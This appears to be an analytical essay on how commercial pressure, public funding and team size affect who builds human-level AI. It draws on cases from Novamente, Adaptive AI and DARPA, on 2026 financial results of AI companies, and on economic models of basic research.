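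His point about time looks weaker now, because no such intelligence arrived in the next twenty years, which was long enough to start several companies in succession. By his own reasoning, a business was a better idea than he thought. His worry about distraction does not depend on the date, but in 2002 he had little evidence for it beyond his own life. He wrote that working directly on the Singularity was the only thing that had got him anywhere.

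### Novamente and Adaptive AI

By December 2004, Goertzel's company Novamente was paying for its work on general AI through consulting and through small businesses that put parts of its system into narrow-AI products. "This is not the right way to build a thinking machine," Goertzel wrote. He said that funding the research with consulting income was "massively" too slow.

This complaint is milder than Yudkowsky's. Novamente kept its goal, and Goertzel was revising a 29-chapter draft about the design at the time. The company mostly lost working hours to its clients. Goertzel also blamed the programming languages and operating systems of the day, which he said took up too much of a developer's time, and more revenue would not have fixed those. Even the appeal for donations mentioned possible partnerships with makers of mobile robots, so the non-profit arm was thinking about customers too.

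Adaptive AI came much closer to what Yudkowsky had predicted. According to *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an undated Emerj interview with Voss, he had already listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it and spent years studying intelligence. He founded Adaptive AI in 2001, and it finished its first general engine in 2008. That year it launched Smart Action, a business that used the engine to automate telephone calls.

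Real-world use did not make the general engine more general, and Voss attributed this to commercial pressure. He said that hard-coding human knowledge into a system is "always quicker and cheaper" if you want good results, which pushes developers towards narrow AI. Suppose a pharmacy's callers keep asking for "the usual". The engineers can spend months improving the engine until it can work out what people mean from context, or an afternoon writing a rule for that pharmacy. The rule is the right decision for the customer. But after several hundred such decisions, the company has an excellent telephone system and its engine is no more general than before.

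Voss later admitted that selling the engine had helped validate his approach but had shifted the company's whole focus to its customers' particular problems. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. In early 2014 he formed a separate company, AGI Innovations, to resume the research. It began a 30-month project to combine the earlier results into a new engine with a deeper understanding of language and some ability to reason about its own thinking.

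Emerj describes Voss as using the success of the telephone business to fund the new laboratory. The $4 million was fifty times what AGIRI had asked the public for in 2004. So the interim product did eventually support general research, after an interruption of about six years. Yudkowsky had advised handing the product to new people and keeping the founders on the research. Voss did roughly the reverse, leaving the product where it was and moving the research out.

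His account may not be fully reliable. He blames customers for a lack of progress that may have had more to do with the engine, and he was raising money for a laboratory without customers, which gave him a reason to stress the harm customers do. But founders seldom volunteer that their company gave up its original purpose for years, which makes that admission more credible.

Two small companies are too few to show that interim products always distract developers from building AI. The Singularity Institute had no interim product to distract it and did not build an AI either, so avoiding products was not enough to succeed.

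### When the general system is the product

Large language models have undermined the claim that general AI earns nothing until it is nearly complete. A single model, trained to predict text, can draft a contract, correct a program or answer a pharmacy's telephone when someone describes the job in ordinary words. The companies that train these models sell access to the general system itself, long before it reaches human level. Demand for this access is broad. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million.

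They also changed Voss's comparison between general and hard-coded systems. Suppose a narrow program costs $250,000 per task, the figure Reason gave for ordinary software in 2002, while a general model costs $100 million to train and $10,000 to fit to each new task. The model saves $240,000 per task, so it becomes cheaper after about 420 tasks. A company with a dozen customers should hard-code, as Voss's did, while a company serving thousands of different needs should train the model. Voss's "always" was therefore too strong, though it was true enough for a firm of Adaptive AI's size. In 2008, moreover, no general model could do the work.

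If the model cost $10 billion, the company would need more than 40,000 tasks to justify the expense, which is one reason few companies can afford to compete in this way.

The main objection today is that language models may themselves be an interim product. If human-level AI needs a different design, the companies selling these models are repeating Adaptive AI's history on a much larger scale, and their revenue would tie them to the wrong approach. The models' steadily widening range of abilities counts against this objection, since Adaptive AI's telephone system did not gradually gain unrelated abilities such as writing software. But the objection will keep some force until a model of this kind reaches human level.

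### Profit-research synergy in the accounts for 2026

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, uses the term profit-research synergy for conditions in which long-term AGI research also earns short-term profits. Novamente and Adaptive AI had very little of it, because their customers paid for work that did not advance general AI. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) found that most active projects were either academic or corporate. Strong synergy could affect which kind is first, because it would give corporate projects a source of money that universities lack.

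The synergy is complete only if better research brings in more revenue and that revenue covers the cost of the research. The latest accounts allow a rough test of both conditions. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures for July to September 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) took Anthropic's figures from its stock-market filing. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) gave those of Google Cloud, the division through which Google sells AI to businesses.

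| July to September 2026 | Revenue | A year earlier | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | A little over a third as much | Loss of $10.9 billion, leaving out pay in shares | −$1.09 | Dina |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $1.4 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | −$0.03 | Nolan |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | About $15.1 billion | Profit of $11.1 billion | +$0.36 | Xinhua |

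The three rows are not quite comparable. OpenAI's loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. With that included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's loss includes share-based pay, along with $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Dina notes that Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the gap in revenue looks wider than it is.

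Better research seems to bring in more revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked OpenAI's revenue growth of nearly 50% in one quarter to demand for newer models and for business products. The quarter before, OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18%, and the company had fallen behind Anthropic for the first time. Price cuts also helped the recovery.

Whether revenue covers the cost of research depends on the company, and Anthropic comes closest. In one quarter its sales covered about 97% of its operating costs, including research, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the return to a loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Most of its net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that holders can convert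 into shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash from its operations than it spent on them in the first half of the year.

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. Its sales covered less than half of its adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion. Its loss for each dollar of revenue had fallen from $1.50 to $1.09, but its total loss still grew because it added $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of costs between the two quarters. OpenAI has strong synergy in the sense that better models sell, but it still depends on investors to pay for the next one.

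Google Cloud's profit doesn't measure the return on Google's AI research, even though the division looks like the clearest success. It also rents out ordinary storage and computing, and it can earn money when customers choose a competitor's model. For example, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Google, Amazon and Microsoft run for their cloud customers.

Operating profit also leaves out much of the initial cost of building data centres, because accountants spread it over the years in which a company uses them. Cash flow includes more of it immediately. According to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, more than four times Google Cloud's profit, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet, which had earlier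 freed DeepMind from having to raise money, had itself raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares to fund its work on AI.

Those investors can lose patience. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% within hours of the results, although its operating income had risen by 30% in a year. Gerut quotes analysts who blamed slower growth in search advertising and the way Alphabet was paying for its data centres, rather than weak customer demand for AI.

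Losses on this scale are compatible with profit-research synergy. Investors are willing to cover them partly because revenue is growing so quickly, much as DeepMind's Atari results reassured its backers before it had anything to sell. Revenue is stronger evidence than a demonstration because it shows what customers will pay. But investors are betting that the last and most expensive models on the way to human-level AI will earn back their cost, and current revenue doesn't show that they will.

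### Whether sales still divert research

Commercial pressure has not gone away, and OpenAI's advertising is the clearest recent example. Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertisements in a chatbot "unsettling" and promised to use them only as a "last resort". OpenAI began showing them in February 2026. A system for placing advertisements does not make a model more general, so the engineers who build it are in much the same position as Novamente's consultants.

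The diversion seems small, however. In August OpenAI said that its advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year, about 2% of the annualised revenue it reported for the end of September. Most of the growth came from other sources. 金融界 reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of the total. Business customers want models that can carry out long and varied tasks, and a laboratory pursuing human-level AI wants much the same. Coding tools, which won Anthropic many of its corporate customers, also help the people who write its research software.

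Competition strengthens this effect. According to Anthropic's filing, lower prices and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively. A laboratory that stopped improving its models could compete with newer ones only on price. The fear of losing customers therefore gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to train the next model in 2026, unlike in 2008, when having a paying customer gave Voss a reason to stop general research.

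Products now compete with research for computing as well as for people. A chip serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use more computing than its other products, so success with customers can leave less for research. Anthropic's expensive purchases of computing at short notice show that it needed more than it had planned for. They are weaker evidence that its research ran short, since the company evidently chose to pay for extra capacity.

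The larger risk comes from long-term contracts. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and the buildings and equipment that support it. Some of these contracts require payment even if Anthropic uses less than it ordered. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, and after that an average of roughly $117 billion a year falls due until the end of 2030. At the end of October Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year.

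Anthropic could survive a pause in sales. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised a further $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But it could not stop selling for many years without defaulting on its computing contracts or renegotiating them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That gives its directors some freedom to turn down revenue, but the company would still be bound by those contracts.

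In this sense, products have taken over the companies, as Yudkowsky feared, but research into more general models has continued because those models are the products. Research unrelated to the next model is more at risk of losing support. A new design that needed five years to match existing models would have to compete for chips with products that earn money today, and a manager with large bills to pay would find it hard to approve.

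Some of the pressure affects a company's values more than its speed. Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to its principles. Losing them would slow Anthropic down, but a company that cared less about safety might release models sooner, so the departures could make it either more or less likely to build human-level AI first.

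### Raising money without a product

A few laboratories have tried to avoid the pressure to release interim products. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only stated goal is a safe AI that can do everything people can, and it planned to build this without releasing other products first. According to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors who included Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia.

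SSI had nothing to sell in either round. Investors got at most about a fifth of the company for its first $1 billion, whereas Thiel's fund had taken nearly half of DeepMind for a tiny fraction of that sum. A company can therefore do without early income if investors believe in it strongly enough.

In July 2026 Nvidia took a further, substantial stake in SSI after a rare look at its research. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the money would let SSI increase its computing tenfold within twelve months. Nvidia gained an important customer as well as a stake in the research, so it is not a typical patient investor. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and the agreement gives it access to large numbers of Nvidia's. In March Nvidia had made a similar deal with Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati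 and released its first model in July.

Few founders could repeat what SSI has done. Sutskever was already famous for his research, and SSI may have been able to skip an interim product partly because its investors had watched OpenAI turn that kind of research into billions of dollars of sales. Voss and Goertzel had no such precedent to point to.

A laboratory without revenue is also limited in what it can spend. By late August SSI had raised $7 billion in all, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). OpenAI lost more than that in the third quarter alone, on top of spending the $10 billion it took from customers. The laboratories with products have a large advantage if human-level AI depends mainly on computing, but SSI's focus could matter more than the extra money if it depends mainly on a new idea. SSI may soon have a product too, since Globes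 thought it could be about to unveil its first.

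## Public funding, universities and research that nobody owns

If human-level AI depends mainly on a new idea, the organisation that finds the idea may not be able to keep it to itself. Ideas are easy to copy, so a company may pay for research that its rivals then use for free. Companies therefore have a reason to leave basic research to others, even when they can wait for results, and this seems to favour universities and governments.

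### Ideas that a company cannot keep

In economics, appropriability is the share of an invention's benefits that its inventor can capture. It is high for a patented drug and almost zero for a mathematical theorem. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained in papers published in 1959 and 1962 why low appropriability holds research back.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. A buyer who does pay can pass it on at almost no cost.

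Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal. But another inventor who reads the result and tests related metals also benefits, and no workable law could make all such people pay. Secrecy doesn't fully protect an idea either, because using the idea reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next job. The problem is worst for basic research, since its results are useful mainly as a starting point for more research.

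Companies have even less reason to fund research with distant benefits when they can keep only part of those benefits. Suppose a line of research costs $50 million and will bring benefits of $1 billion in 20 years, of which the company that pays for it can keep a fifth. Discounted at 10% a year, the benefits are worth about $149 million today, but the company's share is worth only $30 million, so it should not fund the research. If it could keep all the benefits, it should. A government that counts everybody's benefits and discounts at 3% would value them at $554 million, eleven times the cost.

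Arrow concluded that a government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, would need to pay for research. Nelson also favoured doing the research in universities and public laboratories, partly because they are more used to publishing what they find. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his old paper but admitted some mistakes. One was his assumption that nobody could patent the results of basic research, since American patent law had later allowed patents on isolated genes and purified proteins.

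Nelson had also believed that basic researchers give little thought to practical uses, but his own study of the transistor changed his mind. A team at Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company, built an amplifier that worked for reasons they had not predicted, and William Shockley's attempt to explain it led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to include computer science among the fields in which people pursue deep understanding and practical results together. Companies in such fields have more reason to do basic research than the simple theory allows. They may also do it to keep in touch with a research community, according to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg.

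### From the idea to the finished system

Applied to human-level AI, the argument from appropriability has three premises:

Premise 1: Human-level AI needs basic research whose results others can use.

Premise 2: Companies underinvest in such research because they cannot keep the benefits.

Premise 3: Governments and universities do not need to keep the benefits, and they can wait.

Conclusion: Publicly funded researchers will build human-level AI first.

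Even if all the premises are true, they support only the weaker conclusion that publicly funded researchers will find most of the ideas. When a university publishes a method, it makes that method available to every company. The harder early research is to own, the less companies have to spend to build on it, and this may help them build human-level AI first.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recall that PageRank, the method of ranking web pages behind Google's rise, came out of graduate work at Stanford. Stanford patented the method, but Google built the search engine and later had the money to buy DeepMind.

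A finished AI system is much easier to keep from rivals than the ideas behind it. A company can run a model on its own computers and sell the answers, so customers can judge the product without learning how it was made. This avoids much of the problem Arrow identified with selling information. Rivals can still learn from the model's behaviour and hire the people who built it, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept enough of the benefit to take in billions of dollars each quarter.

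Companies have also done some of the basic research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that now compete with Google's. Arrow thought this kind of loss would discourage companies from paying for research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) lists several reasons why large technology companies published anyway, including that open publication helped them recruit and that a new technique was worth more to a company that already had the data and computers to exploit it.

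Arrow thought the company best placed to take such risks was a large corporation with many research projects, each small relative to its revenue. Such a corporation "acts as its own insurance company", he wrote, though imperfectly. Google after 2014 fits that description well, but Novamente was far too small.

### When a line of research should move to a company

The difficulty of profiting from basic research explains why somebody should subsidise it, but a government could in principle pay companies to do it. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers a different explanation for universities. University scientists choose what to work on, while company scientists work on what the owner chooses. Scientists value that freedom, so they accept lower pay to keep it. The paper cites a study of new biology PhDs with several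 job offers, which suggests a pay difference of roughly 20% to 30%.

In their model, a line of research has several stages and earns money only if all of them succeed. At each stage, a scientist who takes the practical approach succeeds with probability p. Left alone, scientists prefer that approach with probability α, and otherwise they do something more interesting that does not advance the project. A university pays them a wage R. A company always makes them take the practical approach, so it has to pay R + (1 − α)z, where z is the compensation they want for doing work they like less. If W is the value of completing the stage, the expected gains are

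company: pW − R − (1 − α)z

university: αpW − R

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − α)(pW − z). The company is therefore the better place when

pW > z

W is the value of the finished product at the last stage, and it is smaller at earlier stages because more can still go wrong and there are more wages to pay. Research should therefore start in a university, if it is worth doing there at all, and move to a company once success is valuable enough. Aghion and colleagues prove that it should never move back, even if some later stages are much harder than earlier ones.

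Suppose a project has four stages and a final product worth $100 million. A university team costs $1 million per stage and works on the practical approach half of the time. A company team costs $3 million per stage and works on it all of the time. Either team has a 50% chance of completing a stage when it works on the practical approach. With these figures, z is $4 million, so a company should take over once completing the stage is worth more than $8 million.

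| Stage | Value of completing it | Expected gain in a university | Expected gain in a company | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.25 million | $0.81 million | $0.63 million | University |
| 2 | $20.5 million | $4.1 million | $7.25 million | Company |
| 3 | $47 million | $10.75 million | $20.5 million | Company |
| 4 | $100 million | $24 million | $47 million | Company |

If the product were worth $200 million instead, the company should do all four stages. The more a product is worth, the earlier companies should take over from universities, and people now expect human-level AI to be worth a great deal. The model therefore suggests that universities matter less today than in 2004, when few investors expected to make any money from it.

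A company can also take over a project too early. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, an eight-stage project has a 7.8% chance of success if it stays in universities for three stages, but only 4.4% if a company takes over after one, because the company hires so few people for the uncertain early work. The example probably exaggerates the gap, since it sets university wages at zero and so lets universities hire without limit. A company may also neglect promising side branches. If one project is two stages from a product and another is five stages away, the company may put everybody on the nearer one, even if the other is worth more at university wages.

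The model fits AI imperfectly. It includes wages but leaves out computing, which has become a large cost. It assumes that companies buy exclusive rights to an idea, whereas most AI research was open to anyone. It also calculates when research should move for the good of society, which companies have no duty to consider.

### American public money from the 1950s to the 1990s

AI began with private money. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a history of American public funding, traces the field's origins to Bell Laboratories and IBM. The private Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. IBM looked like a good place for AI research until about 1960, when an internal report argued strongly against broad support for it.

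The military had already begun to pay for some of the work. The Air Force funded almost all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. From 1962 DARPA, then called ARPA, turned a few small projects into a large field. It supplied most American funding for AI until the 1990s and built up major centres at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For ten to fifteen years, leading researchers hardly had to consider immediate applications.

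That freedom shrank after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to funding research with a direct and apparent military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very sceptical report on AI for a British research council, which helped prompt a similar review in the United States. DARPA moved money away from robotics and towards research with a defined mission. The main university centres kept most of their funding but had to produce more reports and more tangible results.

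In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to building a machine that could understand continuous speech, and planned to fund another five. Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came close to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had agreed beforehand how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

James and Janet Baker developed a statistical method for recognising speech at Carnegie Mellon during the programme. In 1975 they took it to IBM, which was still investing in speech recognition, but they left four years later because they thought IBM was too slow to bring a product to market. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and funded it through custom projects, simpler products and government contracts, including several from DARPA after it resumed funding speech research. In 1997 Dragon launched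 a program that could take ordinary dictation, and IBM released its own within weeks.

The story supports the argument's weaker conclusion, because public money paid for much of the early research and companies built the product. It also counts against Premise 3. DARPA gave up after five years, while IBM, a company with shareholders, carried on. Dragon survived partly by selling interim products, and doing so did not make its founders abandon their goal.

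DARPA's largest commitment to AI began in 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing Program and promised $1 billion over ten years. Federal funding for AI, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, and the share for applied research grew from 58% to 69%. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry. The programme aimed to build three military systems, including a self-driving vehicle, but the contractors struggled to meet their milestones and interest moved to other uses of fast computers, such as weather modelling. DARPA's budget for basic research in the information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

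### DARPA in the mid-2000s

When AGIRI made its appeal in December 2004, American computer scientists were already complaining that DARPA had lost patience with long-term research. According to *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005), the Senate Armed Services Committee had investigated in 2003 whether the agency had diverted money from basic research to near-term goals.

*The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.*, the record of a May 2005 hearing of the House Committee on Science, gives DARPA's own figures for its spending on computer science. The total rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the amount going to universities fell 43%, from $214 million to $123 million. Funding for university work on intelligent software, the category closest to AI, fell from about $28 million to about $8 million. The agency also reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months to decide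 whether to continue them. In IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*, a researcher whose grants came up for renewal every two years called even that "a very short horizon" for a university.

DARPA explained that more of its work had become secret, which kept most universities out, and that intelligent software had moved beyond fundamental research. The second claim looks wrong in hindsight, since researchers had yet to develop most of the methods behind today's models. DARPA denied having abandoned long-term work, but the CRA, an association of computing researchers, took DARPA's answers as an admission that its unclassified work had become increasingly short-term. The House committee's record includes a newspaper article in which Robert Kahn, a former DARPA administrator, defended the changes as a response to a new kind of war.

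Some researchers contrasted this with the Vietnam War years, when DARPA supported John McCarthy's Stanford laboratory and its attempt to build machines with human abilities. They remembered that period too fondly, since Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment during the same war.

DARPA still funded some ambitious AI under the name of cognitive systems. From 2003 it paid SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, to lead the development of CALO, an office assistant meant to learn from its user. SRI spun off a company, Siri, from this work, and Apple bought it in 2010. After starting CALO, DARPA also funded the BICA programme and made the 2008 award to IBM and its university partners. These projects had broad aims, but DARPA divided them into short phases and gave companies a large role.

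Researchers who lost DARPA's support could apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science. By 2004 the NSF provided 86% of federal money for basic computer science at universities, according to CRA's *Concerns about the Status of the Federal Effort in IT R&D* (2005). But its computing directorate was accepting only 16% of proposals, down from 32% five years earlier. David Patterson reported the decline in *The State of Funding For New Initiatives in Computer Science and Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM. He thought such low rates made reviewers more conservative, and quoted a young scientist who believed a proposal was doomed if a review opened by calling it very ambitious.

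A proposal to build a thinking machine was ambitious, so Goertzel was probably right that Novamente had little chance of a large grant. But companies were not filling the gap. Patterson noted that Microsoft spent $7.5 billion on research and development but put less than 5% of it into long-term work, and that Cisco, Dell and Oracle had no research laboratories at all. Arrow's prediction about companies was accurate here, but his hope that governments would make up for them was less so.

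### Neural networks in Canada

The most important public investment in AI of these years came from a much smaller funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that receives money from governments and private donors. In 2004 it agreed to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Geoffrey Hinton had proposed with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others (CIFAR, 2024). Yann LeCun also joined the programme.

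The group studied artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the links between many simple units. Most AI researchers had lost interest in these networks, but Hinton had long believed that research on them would eventually converge on the learning methods that evolution had found. The programme gave its members regular contact with the few others who took the approach seriously. It continued for more than 20 years, later under the name Learning in Machines & Brains.

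CIFAR had backed Hinton before. Its first programme, launched in 1983, was on AI and robotics, and CIFAR quotes Hinton as saying that a fellowship was part of the reason he moved to Canada in 1987. That programme lasted about ten years, according to CIFAR's *40 Years*, so even this unusually patient funder left a gap of roughly ten years before the next one.

CIFAR probably did more to keep a small research community together through an unfashionable period than to produce any single discovery. Marvin Minsky wrote his doctoral thesis on neural networks in 1954, long before CIFAR existed, although blogTO's *Ontario government cuts funding for artificial intelligence research* (2019) reports a belief that CIFAR helped bring about their invention. LeCun developed his best-known method, the convolutional network for recognising images, largely at Bell Laboratories. Hinton told a newspaper that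 he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR, but he was protesting against cuts at the time and had good reason to be generous.

Once the methods worked, companies adopted them quickly. In 2010 Google used convolutional networks to blur faces and number plates in Street View, its collection of street photographs (CIFAR lists this among its successes). In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The next year Google bought their tiny company and hired all three. LeCun set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 while keeping his post at New York University. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal.

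Sutskever carried publicly supported knowledge to several organisations. He trained in Hinton's university group, worked at Google, helped found OpenAI and then started SSI. Job changes like his spread knowledge, as Arrow had expected. Companies could read the universities' AI papers for free, but they paid a great deal for people who knew how to make the methods work.

The timing fits the model by Aghion and colleagues reasonably well. Universities and CIFAR supported neural networks while the chance of a valuable result seemed small, and companies moved in when the 2012 contest made that chance look much larger. But in the model, companies pay scientists more to make up for their lost freedom, and Hinton and LeCun probably lost little, since both continued to publish. A company that offers better pay, better computers and nearly as much freedom takes away most of the university's advantage.

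### Whether public money was patient

DARPA funded AI for decades, but the researchers it supported could seldom count on its money for that long. Its speech programme got five years of funding. By 2005, a university project might face a decision after 12 months on whether it would continue, so it was no more secure than DeepMind was before Google bought it.

Arrow mentioned an argument by his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments tend to avoid risky inventions and centralise their decisions too much. Officials do not need to make a profit, but they have to justify their spending to legislators, and a war or a critical report can change the results those legislators want. Successful fields can lose funding too. Ontario made its cuts in 2019, after Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

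Unpopular ideas survived partly because there were several funders. The Bakers moved between a university, two companies and DARPA contracts, and Hinton found a fellowship in another country. There was less choice within the United States. At AAAI's *AI Funding Seminar* in November 2007, all five funders on the programme were American government agencies, four of them in defence or intelligence. If those agencies agreed that an idea was unpromising, an American university researcher had few other places to seek funding.

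Premise 3 is therefore only partly true. Public funders have supported AI for longer than any single investor has, often without expecting anything they could sell. But they funded the field more reliably than any particular approach to it, and a project to build human-level AI would have needed steady funding for one approach.

### What universities contribute now

Universities still publish more than the leading AI companies, but the companies' papers have more influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI research from six American universities and five companies between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided the credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

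The universities, which included Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, produced 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper. The companies produced 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper. Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. OpenAI and Anthropic had only about 60 papers each.

Citations are an imperfect guide to who is ahead. Many people cite a paper because they use the model it describes, and the study leaves out universities outside the United States, some of which are strong in AI. But Strauss and colleagues warn that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves, and secret methods can't be cited, so the figures may understate the companies' lead in knowledge. Nelson preferred universities because they tend to publish, and that reason seems more relevant as companies grow more secretive.

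Companies also recruit large numbers of researchers and graduates from leading universities, according to Klinger and colleagues, and many academics hold posts at both a university and a company. Chesterman and Loy wrote in January 2026 that the centre of AI research has moved "decisively from universities to private laboratories", which have privileged access to data, computing and engineering talent. They cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for work on proteins at DeepMind.

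Universities still seem to have an advantage in the variety of their AI research. Klinger and colleagues analysed papers on a large preprint server and found that AI research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other academic work. Companies concentrated on neural networks that need a lot of data and computing. The study's data end before the boom in language models, which may well have narrowed the field further.

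Variety matters because nobody can be sure which approach will lead to human-level AI. Arrow argued for starting with many lines of research and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in, and neural networks were once one such line. If today's approach is sufficient, the universities' other projects will have little effect on who comes first, but otherwise one of them might supply what is missing.

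Chesterman and Loy advise universities not to compete with companies at the frontier and to concentrate on judging and preserving the quality of knowledge. This is sensible advice about building the largest models, but a university could take it too far and stop looking for alternatives to them. A university that found an alternative would still be unlikely to build human-level AI first, because it would probably publish the idea, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could start testing it the same day with far more computers and some of the university's former students.

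## The cost of building: small teams against large companies

A company's extra computers matter only if human-level AI takes a lot of computing to build. In the mid-2000s, many people who hoped to build it thought the hard part was finding the right design, and that a few good programmers could then do the rest. If so, a rich company had little advantage over a start-up or a charity. Others thought it would need far more contributions than a small team could make. Neither group said much about the price of hardware, which became the largest cost.

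### One architect or many contributors

Michael Wilson argued in 2005 that a large team would be of little use. Programmers can usually divide up a project because each only needs to know how the other parts connect to their own, not how those parts work inside. Wilson thought a general intelligence would not divide so neatly. He had tried to design one with other people, and it had not worked. He would not have been surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out that person's instructions.

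Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, brought the argument to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the Singularity, and disagreed with it. His signature linked to Voss's company, Adaptive AI. He pointed out that Google looked like one simple idea from two graduate students, but other people had designed its clusters of cheap computers, its file system and the software that divided large calculations among machines. He also thought that a person working alone gets stuck or avoids the dull problems. He left open how many people AI would need, though he doubted it would take a whole business unit of Microsoft.

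Corwin had the better evidence, because he could name the parts of a real product that its founders had not designed. Wilson relied on a colleague's saying and his own failed collaboration. But Corwin did not discuss the fact that Google had the money to hire those engineers and buy those machines.

The Singularity Institute had a different reason to think that a small team might be enough. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design would do most of the later work. The team would only have to build a good enough starting point, and a small lead could become a large one before richer competitors caught up.

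### Goertzel's 33 people

In 2010 Goertzel worked out the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress. He had just finished drafting a 900-page book about his design, which his colleagues were building in OpenCog. He wanted ten people to program the AI, five to make it run well on a network of computers, and ten to work on robots and virtual worlds. Another eight, including Goertzel, would test, document and manage the project.

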